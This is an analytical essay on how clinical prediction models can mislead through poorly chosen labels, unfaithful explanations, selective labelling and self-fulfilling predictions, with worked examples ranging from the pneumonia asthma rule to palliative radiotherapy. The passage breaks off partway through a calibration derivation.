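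London adds that choosing a model for its readability can lead to deaths if it misses tumours that an opaque model would have found. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless it can be shown to have an offsetting benefit. Patients may agree. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) cites a citizens' jury study in which people were less inclined to put explanation ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

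He also draws a different lesson from the asthma rule. He agrees with Caruana that the prediction was correct for some uses, and concludes that developers should work out which judgments a dataset can support, validate the model for those judgments and use it only for them. He warns that being able to read the model may even make misuse more likely, because people who see an association are tempted to treat it as a cause they can act on.

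The history partly supports his view. Ambrosino and colleagues had recognised, by thinking about the data, that their labels described only hospital patients. But they had only a general worry until the rule singled out asthma.

### Whether validation covers the decision

It then matters what developers validate. If validation means comparing predictions with labels, the pneumonia models had already passed. London also wants prospective trials that compare a system with standard care on clinically important outcomes before hospitals adopt it, and Grote (2023) credits him for this in *The Allure of Simplicity*. Such a trial would test the decision to send patients home, because extra deaths among them would count against the system whether or not anyone understood the cause.

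A trial's average result can still hide the problem. In the invented pneumonia example, 1,000 of 10,000 patients have asthma, and sending them home causes 180 extra deaths. Suppose the system also improves care for the other 9,000, cutting their death rate from 11% to 8.5% and preventing 225 deaths. Overall, there would be 45 fewer deaths in the trial. The hospital would then adopt a system under which asthmatic patients die more than three times as often as before.

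The investigators could analyse patients with asthma separately, but they would need a reason to choose that group over others, and a readable model can supply one. This seems the best argument for using interpretability alongside London's trials. Reading the model suggests which patients to examine, and the trial shows whether they come to harm. Neither helps with an outcome that nobody thought to measure. If patients also care about months spent in hospital, a trial that measures only deaths is as incomplete as the model.

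### Two defences of interpretable models

Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems could bring large benefits, but they object to automatically putting accuracy first, because a doctor has to interpret a prediction before it can help the patient. They cite research on *algorithm aversion* showing that people often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would produce better results. This is more common among experts, and among people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake or to whom its workings seem opaque.

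Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors alone are right 75% of the time. An opaque model is right 90% of the time, but doctors follow it in only half of cases. A readable model is right 86% of the time, and doctors follow it in nine cases out of ten. If doctors are no more likely to follow good advice than bad, the readable model raises their accuracy to 84.9% and the opaque one raises it to only 82.5%, even though the opaque model is more accurate on its own.

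That possibility is real, but the argument does not favour interpretability as such. If accuracy on the labels can't establish that patients benefit, interpretability can't either. Only a trial would show which system helps patients more. London already asks for such trials, so the disagreement is narrower than the exchange over "lethal prejudice" suggests.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that designers have reason to build interpretable systems simply because clinicians may prefer them. This is weaker support, because doctors can want explanations that don't protect them from AI errors. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 88% considered it important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Yet across the types of explanation tested, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses.

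The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may not always exist. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models can match neural networks when the data consist of meaningful features such as age and blood pressure. The 2015 pneumonia results are consistent with her argument, since the readable additive model had the highest AUC. Images are harder to handle this way, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor.

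Grote's defence is conditional, because he accepts that many things in medicine are opaque and asks when opacity gets in the way of a purpose, such as judging whether a model will work elsewhere. He thinks London's comparison with drugs fails for this purpose. Researchers often assume that a drug's average effect will carry over from a trial to ordinary practice, but a model's performance can drop sharply at another hospital in the same city. In one of Grote's examples, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists in development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it could not grade. A trial in one place is therefore limited evidence about how a model will perform in another, and knowing what the model relies on helps people judge whether the differences between the two places matter.

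Grote distinguishes "strong" interpretability by design, which uses simple models such as regressions and small decision trees, from a "moderate" kind that builds readable parts into a neural network. He doubts that the strong kind can replace the best networks for images. His example of the moderate kind is a mammography model by Barnett and colleagues, which compares a suspicious area with prototypes learned partly from outlines that radiologists drew. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that nobody yet knows how it compares with an unconstrained network, or whether it reduces doctors' errors. He acknowledges that his preference for such models rests partly on a value judgement. He would rather have stable, reasonably well-understood performance than a model that does extremely well in some conditions and fails badly in others.

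### Explanations added afterwards

Many medical systems use *post hoc* explanations, which a separate procedure produces after the model is trained. For images, these are usually saliency maps or heatmaps, which colour the regions that most influenced the output. For patient records, methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature contributed to the output. Developers who display a heatmap with each prediction expect it to alert doctors when the model has relied on the wrong part of the image, according to *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026).

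Hatherley and colleagues object that a post hoc explanation only approximates the model's computation, so its user may not know how faithful it is or why to accept it. A doctor who doubted the model may therefore doubt the explanation too. In support, Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 article by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam that calls current explanation methods a "false hope" for healthcare.

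Experiments give this objection some support. Grote describes a test by Adebayo and colleagues, who made saliency maps for trained networks and for untrained ones with random settings. Several popular methods often produced much the same map for both. A map that looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything can't show what it has learned. Another team later found similar problems with medical images.

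Grote points out that even a faithful map shows clinicians where to look but not what to see. If it highlights a patch of lung, the doctor still doesn't know whether the model treated the patch as fluid, infection or a flaw in the image. But Grote considers such maps useful for spotting glaring errors, such as a Covid-19 model's reliance on text printed on the X-ray.

Grote admits that the line between built-in and added explanations is blurry, since developers can place a similar map inside a network's last layers or on top of it. A more useful test may be whether the explanation a person reads also produces the prediction. The additive pneumonia model meets this test because its graphs sum to the prediction, and redrawing one changes the output.

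*Concept bottleneck* models partly meet this test. They estimate concepts that experts have named, then use them to produce an output. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, report an example in which experts' corrections improved a model's assessment of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. Such corrections help when a model misreads the image, but not when the assessment is the wrong target.

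### Experiments on catching a faulty model

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend testing explanations on the real task, for instance by checking whether they help people identify errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment of this kind in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and gave them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

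Each clinician was to diagnose two patients unaided and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
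| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result is compatible with the heatmaps doing slight harm or recovering more than half of the lost accuracy. Even at the upper end of the interval, clinicians would have done about 4 points worse than with no model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in a passage on the counterproductive effects of transparency, but accuracy fell slightly further without the explanations. The fall therefore suggests that the explanations failed to offset the model's bias, rather than that they misled clinicians.

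Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the heatmaps highlighted bone, connect bone density with age, and conclude that the model was using age instead of signs of infection.

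An error like the asthma rule would be harder to catch from a heatmap. The heatmap for a network trained on deaths under past care could highlight exactly the diseased part of the lung even if the network predicted the wrong quantity for the decision.

Other experiments give mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of whether explanations affect performance, of which five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions. It reached 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps, but this further gain was not statistically significant. By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration in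 Healthcare* reports a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

The reader's expertise may account for some of this variation. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not improve it significantly compared with no explanation. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, describes a study of skin-disease diagnosis in which non-experts trusted explanations written by a large language model whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Wrong AI advice did not mislead the primary care clinicians in the study.

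Medical training is not reliable protection, though. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But physicians' resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%. Advice with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole change.

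If the citations do explain the difference, they raise accuracy by 43 percentage points in cases where the model could correct the physician and lower it by 57 in cases where it could mislead the physician. They make the advice more persuasive without making physicians better at judging it, so they would improve overall accuracy only if the first kind of case is at least 1.3 times as common as the second. That is plausible for this model, since its advice produced nearly five beneficial changes for every harmful one. It is much less certain for a model used on unfamiliar patients.

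Even direct evidence may not be enough for physicians to recognise an AI system's error. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians an AI system that wrongly classified fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. All the patients were equally sensitive, and the physicians could have learned this from the feedback they received as they treated a series of them, but they struggled to do so. How a system presents its advice may affect whether users accept its errors. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes earlier research in which users often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to review the case deliberately.

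### What a faithful explanation cannot supply

Suppose the explanation is accurate and the doctor reads it correctly. The pneumonia model predicts a 7% risk for a patient with asthma, and the doctor realises that the figure is lower because earlier patients with asthma received intensive care. The doctor now knows not to rely on 7%, but still doesn't know the patient's risk if treated at home. London suggests that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple system would learn that asthmatic patients are at high risk without intensive care. That requires records of enough comparable patients who didn't receive intensive care, which an explanation can't provide.

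A *counterfactual explanation* describes how a change in the inputs would change the model's output. In the invented figures, changing "asthma" to "no asthma" raises the predicted risk from 7% to 11%. This is true of the model, but despite the name, it does not describe a counterfactual outcome of treatment. A doctor who mistook it for one would conclude that asthma protects people.

Explanations don't contain the patient's values either. The two hypothetical patients with a 15% risk, whose treatment thresholds were 10% and 25%, could have identical records. A perfect explanation of the 15% would then be the same for both, although only the first should have the treatment. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a reasoner reached a judgment, from a justification, which shows why the judgment is a good one. To justify treating either patient, the doctor has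 to ask how much they mind the side effects.

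## Health cost as a stand-in for health need

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help decide who gets one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used commercial algorithm that ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost in the following year.

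The program predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker, because less money was spent on their care than on that of equally ill White patients. The label in the pneumonia project was the outcome doctors cared about, although past treatment had altered it, whereas cost was a proxy for health need and reflected patients' access to care as well as their health.

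### The same score, different health

The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and the quantity it was trained to predict, which outsiders rarely get to see. They linked these to the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

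Let R be the score and Y some quantity the score is supposed to track. The score is equally well calibrated for both groups if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have similar health costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

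Both results can be true because spending differed between equally ill Black and White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialist care but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and lower trust in the health system. A more accurate cost model would not have helped, because even a perfect one would rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient whose care cost more.

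The disparity appeared only when the researchers compared patients' health. Counting the patients selected would not have revealed it. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically identified for the programme, so the selection might have seemed to favour them.

To estimate the size of the disparity, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on the conditions patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance, so the 46.5% is a better guide to the size of the disparity than to what new software could achieve.

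### What another label would change

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They tested each model on a third of the data that it had not seen. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

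| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict reasonably well by the usual standards, but the Black share of the highest-risk group is nearly twice as large with the model trained on chronic conditions as with the one trained on total cost. The chronic-conditions model captures less of the total cost, as expected, but almost as much of the avoidable cost. This matters because care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases some other costs, such as primary care. A health system that wanted to prevent those crises would have given up very little by training the model on chronic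 conditions instead of total cost.

Doctors' judgement did not make up for the label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate the correction, since by the researchers' own test the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83).

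After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then kept the same data and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. (Chicago Booth's summary of the study gives 86%, but these counts work out to 84%.) Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the new label included a prediction of chronic conditions and bias was measured by counting them. The result shows that the existing software could produce a very different ranking, but not that patients would fare better under it.

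### Why convenient labels win

The social sciences have long had methods for checking whether a recorded quantity measures what people take it to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply these methods to machine learning. They use *construct* to mean an abstract quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a set of measurements captures the construct in a meaningful and useful way, and establishing it takes several kinds of evidence.

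For care management, the construct to measure is how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems replaced benefit with need, and developers replaced need with cost. Cost has *face validity* because sicker people generally cost more. It does worse on *content validity*, the extent to which a measure captures the whole construct and nothing else, because cost also depends on access to care. It fails on *predictive validity*, the extent to which the measurements predict related quantities that the model left out. Patients with the same predicted cost should have been about equally ill, but they were not. The usual test on held-back patients doesn't check predictive validity in this sense.

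Jacobs and Wallach also warn about *convergent validity*, or agreement with other measures of the same construct. Agreement gives false reassurance if the other measures share the same flaw, as they often did in this industry. The Society of Actuaries had compared the accuracy of ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. A developer who switched to a health label would probably have done worse in that comparison.

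Jacobs and Wallach classified a failure that others had already found, so their analysis can't show that developers using these checks would have caught it. But the decisive check was not difficult. The program's inputs already included diagnoses, and the manufacturer repeated the whole analysis on its own data once someone asked.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give some idea of how teams choose their targets. One of them spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American company and observed a project on car loans for people with poor credit. A subsidiary sold these people's details to car dealers as leads and wanted to improve the leads' "quality". The team decided that a good lead was one that a dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which were available for only about a tenth of the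 leads, and only as ranges. After someone pointed out that dealers usually rejected people with scores below 500, the team defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500.

Each step made the problem easier to solve with the available data and changed who would benefit from the system. Matching people to the dealers most likely to accept them would have given almost everyone some chance of a loan. With the 500 cut-off, dealers might never have heard about people below it. Passi and Barocas report that the team did not explicitly debate the ethics of its choices, and that business requirements, cost and available data had much more influence. The company eventually halted the project because the model could not distinguish people just above 500 from those just below.

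This was one project in a different industry, so it is only indirect evidence about healthcare. Convenience was also not the only reason to use cost, since care management is partly meant to save money. Still, the comparison suggests why developers kept cost as a target. Insurers record it for every patient they cover, in a single unit, and models predict it reasonably well. The car-loan team dropped credit scores as its target because the model performed badly, but developers whose cost model performs well have no similar reason to reconsider.

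### Training on patients' own reports

Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict how much knee pain patients reported. This label is less conventional than the osteoarthritis severity grades that radiologists assign from X-rays, but a model trained to reproduce those grades would also miss whatever they leave out. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents this approach as new because the researchers built the model specifically to remedy a health disparity.

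According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the data came from people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on 2,877 people and validated it on another 1,295. The network used only the X-ray to predict each knee's score on a standard pain questionnaire. *Assessing Pain Research* reports that its predictions matched patients' reports 61% better than traditional measures did and accounted for about five times as much of the racial disparity in pain.

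The researchers measured that disparity as the difference in average pain between racial groups after accounting for severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Black patients report pain 10 points worse than White patients, and that accounting for radiologists' grades reduces the gap to 9 points. A measure that accounts for five times as much of the gap would reduce it to 5 points. Features of the X-ray that the grades miss would then account for part of the gap that had looked unrelated to the state of the knee.

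Patients' reports aren't a perfect label either, because two people with the same damage may describe their pain differently. But these patients usually see a doctor because they are in pain, so their reports are closer to the clinical problem than the grade is. The reports still don't show whether surgery would relieve the pain.

### Diagnoses that exist only for tested patients

A health label may have some of the same bias as a cost label. A chronic condition enters the records only if someone diagnoses it, so people with poor access to care may appear healthier than they are. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, which examines predicting acute coronary syndrome from electrocardiograms (ECGs), shows how much harm such gaps can do even when the recorded diagnoses are accurate.

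Doctors confirm the syndrome by cardiac catheterisation, threading a tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages. They do this only for patients they already suspect have the syndrome, so only those patients have labels. The researchers trained three models on the ECGs of catheterised emergency patients to predict who would have an artery opened or bypassed within ten days. Among these patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770.

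The researchers then applied the models to patients who had received neither catheterisation nor a stress test. These patients had no diagnosis to compare against, so the researchers used serious cardiac events within 30 days as the outcome. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than random scoring, which means the models tended to give lower scores to patients who had an event than to those who did not.

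An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs, 100 have a form of the disease that doesn't show on an ECG. Doctors suspect it from symptoms and blood tests, so they catheterise 90 of those 100 but only 45 of the 900 healthy patients. Another 1,000 patients have suspicious ECGs, and 300 of them have the disease. Doctors catheterise 80% of those who have the disease and 80% of those who don't.

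| ECG | Ill, all patients | Ill, tested patients | Ill, untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 67% | 1% |
| Suspicious | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A model trained only on the ECGs of tested patients will learn that a normal ECG means a higher risk, because its data leave out the symptoms that led doctors to test people with normal ECGs. This pattern is correct for the tested patients, including any held back for a test set, but badly wrong for everyone else. In the researchers' simulations, reweighting the tested patients by their ECGs alone did not fix the problem. It worked only when it also used the information that had guided the doctors, which real records may not contain.

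The choice of target made a large difference. The researchers trained further models at a hospital in Chongqing, where every patient in the dataset had undergone catheterisation, and applied them to the same untested patients. Models trained on particular types of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without any change in the ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Serious cardiac events occurred in 34.3% of the tenth of patients it scored lowest, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest. A model trained on all forms of the syndrome had an AUC of 0.517, barely better than chance.

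These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for the missing diagnoses, because some people with the disease have no event within 30 days and some events have other causes. One of the successful models was trained on a type of heart attack that can also occur with a normal ECG, so the explanation doesn't fully predict which targets will fail.

The researchers recommend choosing targets that the model's inputs can reveal, and evaluating models on patients whom doctors did not select for testing. The first recommendation makes the target easier to learn, but the target then covers less of the clinical problem. For example, a model trained only on heart attacks that show on an ECG may rank patients better, but its low scores can't rule out unstable angina, which doctors also need to find.

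### Need and benefit

Even a perfect measure of need would not determine who should get a place in a care management programme. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit most requires estimating the treatment effect for each patient. Health systems avoid making these estimates by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit the most.

Suppose a programme has 100 places. One group of 100 patients has advanced illness and would average 3 hospital stays each next year without the programme and 2.9 with it. Another 100 patients are less ill and would average 1.5 stays each without it and 0.9 with it. A correct ranking by need gives every place to the first group and prevents 10 hospital stays, while giving the places to the second group would prevent 60. A health system may still want to help the sickest people first, but it would need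 a reason other than the number of hospital stays prevented.

It is also unclear how selecting patients by expected benefit instead of need would affect the racial disparity. If Black patients cost less because nobody coordinates their care, a programme that coordinates it might help them more than equally ill White patients. If they cost less because they can't take time off work, extra appointments might help them less. The study can't distinguish these possibilities, because it compares patients' health at a given score, not their outcomes with and without the programme. It gives strong evidence that cost is a poor measure of need, but the case for replacing cost with chronic conditions still depends on the assumption that patients in greater need benefit more.

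### Whether the labels have changed

Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum, the company behind the algorithm, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients. The enrolment figures weaken this defence, at least for the hospital in the study. Doctors there had information besides the score, yet the patients they enrolled were about as likely to be Black as patients picked at random from the same score bands.

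New York's regulators told the company to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the findings, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the researchers had meanwhile begun working with the developer on a fix. They hoped to include better health measures in a future version and to prompt other manufacturers to do the same.

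These accounts all date from 2019, and none shows that a new label went into routine use at Optum or elsewhere. The successful experiment with the combined label is therefore not evidence that the industry has changed. A hospital that has both the scores and its patients' diagnoses could check its own software by repeating the comparison.

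## Palliative radiotherapy: predicted survival is not benefit from treatment

A health system that gives extra care to its sickest patients assumes they will benefit most. Doctors sometimes assume the opposite about burdensome treatments and reserve them for the patients likely to live longest. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical cancer centre to show how an accurate model can make this second assumption harmful.

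A cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy, which is meant to relieve symptoms rather than cure, to everyone with end-stage cancer. Radiotherapy has side effects, and experts advise treating fewer people. Researchers therefore build a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether the patient will be alive in six months. The centre then treats only patients with a high predicted chance of survival, assuming that the side effects are justifiable for them. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer receive the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from patients it would have helped.

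The centre is invented, and the claim that fast-growing tumours respond better is based on a 1966 article by Breur. But the reasoning behind the policy is also used in practice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is intended to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

### How survival falls while the AUC rises

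Suppose the centre has 1,000 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. Their chances of surviving six months, again invented, are as follows:

| Tumour | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% |

At first the centre treats all 1,000 patients. Of the 500 with slow tumours, 350 survive, and of the 500 with fast tumours, 250 survive, so overall survival is 60%. A model trained on these records predicts 70% survival for slow tumours and 50% for fast ones, and both predictions are perfectly calibrated.

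The centre then treats only patients with a predicted survival above, say, 60%. Nothing changes for those with slow tumours, but only 150 of the 500 patients with fast tumours now survive. Overall survival falls to 50%. It would have been the same if nobody had been treated, so the 500 patients who still receive radiotherapy have its side effects without living any longer.

This model gives only two scores, so its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of non-survivors who had the lower score.

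| | Treating everyone | Treating only slow tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors who had slow tumours | 350 of 600 (58.3%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Deaths among patients with fast tumours | 250 of 400 (62.5%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |

The model's predictions are the same in both columns, but they rank patients better in the second because the patients ranked lower now die more often. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better in practice than in development, while 100 more patients in every 1,000 were dying within six months.

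### Risk and treatment effect

The centre used a prediction of how long patients would live to decide whom radiotherapy would help. Its records could not answer the second question, because every patient had received radiotherapy and nobody had seen the outcome without it. The same records are compatible with very different treatment effects. In each row below, survival with radiotherapy is 70% for slow tumours and 50% for fast ones, as the centre observed:

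| Who benefits | Slow, untreated | Fast, untreated | Overall survival if only slow tumours treated | Overall survival if only fast tumours treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fast tumours | 70% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Both equally | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Only slow tumours | 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

The centre's policy is the worse choice in the first row and the better one in the third. In the second row, if the centre can treat only half of its patients, which half it chooses doesn't affect overall survival. The model would make identical predictions in all three situations, and more records or a better algorithm would not help distinguish them.

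Risk can still be a reasonable guide to benefit when there is evidence of how the two are related. If a cholesterol drug prevented a quarter of heart attacks whatever a person's starting risk, it would lower a 20% risk by 5 percentage points and a 4% risk by 1 point. Treating people at high risk first would then prevent the most heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues accept that people at high cardiovascular risk probably benefit more from such drugs. But trials have measured the effect of these drugs, whereas the cancer centre only assumed an effect.

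*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) recommends models for *prediction under intervention*, which estimate a patient's outcome under each available treatment. It also describes how to test a treatment policy on data from an ordinary randomised trial, by looking only at patients whose randomly assigned treatment matched the policy.

Suppose a trial had randomly assigned half of each tumour group to radiotherapy, with the survival rates in the worked example. To evaluate a policy of treating only slow tumours, the centre could count survivors among the patients whose assigned treatment agreed with it. Of the 250 treated patients with slow tumours, 175 survived, and of the 250 untreated patients with fast tumours, 75 survived, giving an overall survival rate of 50%. The same calculation for treating only fast tumours gives 300 survivors out of 500, or 60%.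 The centre could therefore have discovered its mistake before withholding treatment from anyone on the basis of the model's predictions. However, the calculation assumes that doctors would follow the policy, and individual trials are often too small to support such calculations for many kinds of patient.

Six-month survival also doesn't fully measure the benefit of a palliative treatment. Radiotherapy might relieve the pain of someone with a slow-growing tumour without extending their life, and none of these figures would show that relief.

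### Why validation guidelines miss the problem

*From algorithms to action* applies the same example to patients with stage IV lung cancer and discusses whether existing standards would have stopped the model. The American Joint Committee on Cancer publishes a checklist for judging whether a prediction model is good enough to endorse. The checklist includes defining the patient population and testing the model on outside data, but it allows developers to ignore which treatments patients received. According to van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, the lung cancer model could meet every item and still harm patients.

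The checklist's strongest test is prospective validation, in which researchers follow new patients and compare their outcomes with the predictions. If doctors keep treating patients as before, the model passes, because it was trained on data from patients who received the same care. But the model is meant to change that care, so the test checks its predictions under a condition that will no longer hold once doctors use them.

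Researchers could instead let doctors use the model during the validation study. *From algorithms to action* says the model would still be accurate, since it predicted a poor outlook for patients with fast tumours and they did die sooner. In the worked example, the model still ranks patients correctly but is no longer well calibrated, because it predicts 50% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 30% survive. A study that reported calibration would therefore show that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination.

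### When harm and good discrimination coincide

The 2025 paper sets out when a model can do harm without any fall in its AUC. The model f gives each patient a probability of the outcome Y, and doctors treat those whose probability is above a threshold. The past treatment policy is π0 and the new one, based on the model, is πf. Van Amsterdam and colleagues then define two terms:

- A model and its threshold are *self-fulfilling* if the AUC stays the same or rises after deployment: AUC(πf) ≥ AUC(π0).
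- A model is *harmful* for a group of patients if their average outcome is worse under πf than it was under π0.

The results depend on simplifying assumptions. The treatment, the outcome and the patient feature (such as slow or fast) each have only two values. Doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and under the new policy they treat only one of the two groups. The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

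With these assumptions, treatment changes for only one group. The AUC rises if the gap between the two groups' outcomes widens, and falls if it narrows without reversing. A wider gap can mean that the group with the better outlook has improved or that the other group has got worse. To tell which has happened, one has to know whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Treated under the new policy | Treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
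|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The cancer centre belongs in the first row. It withdrew treatment from the group with the poor outlook, so the AUC can rise only if that group's survival falls.

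Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a policy favours patients with a good outlook and the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of survival, the model's AUC can't fall, whether it was originally high or low. Under these assumptions, a hospital that stops giving an effective treatment to patients with a poor outlook won't see a drop in AUC, even though those patients are harmed. In the radiotherapy case the treatment worked better for these patients than for others, but a policy can do harm without lowering the AUC as long as the treatment it withholds helps them at all. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

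"Harmful" here means that the outcome that the model predicts is worse than before. If a shortage forces a hospital to treat fewer patients, some may do worse under any policy. Harm in this sense then includes the effects of the shortage as well as those of the model, and doesn't show whether another way of rationing would have been better.

### What unchanged calibration means

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for each group of patients, either treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is "useless for decision-making".

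The result follows from a short calculation. A model that was calibrated before deployment predicts each group's outcome under the old policy. For a group with feature x, the gap between observed and predicted outcomes after deployment is therefore

(πf(x) − π0(x)) × (P(Y(1) = 1 | x) − P(Y(0) = 1 | x)).

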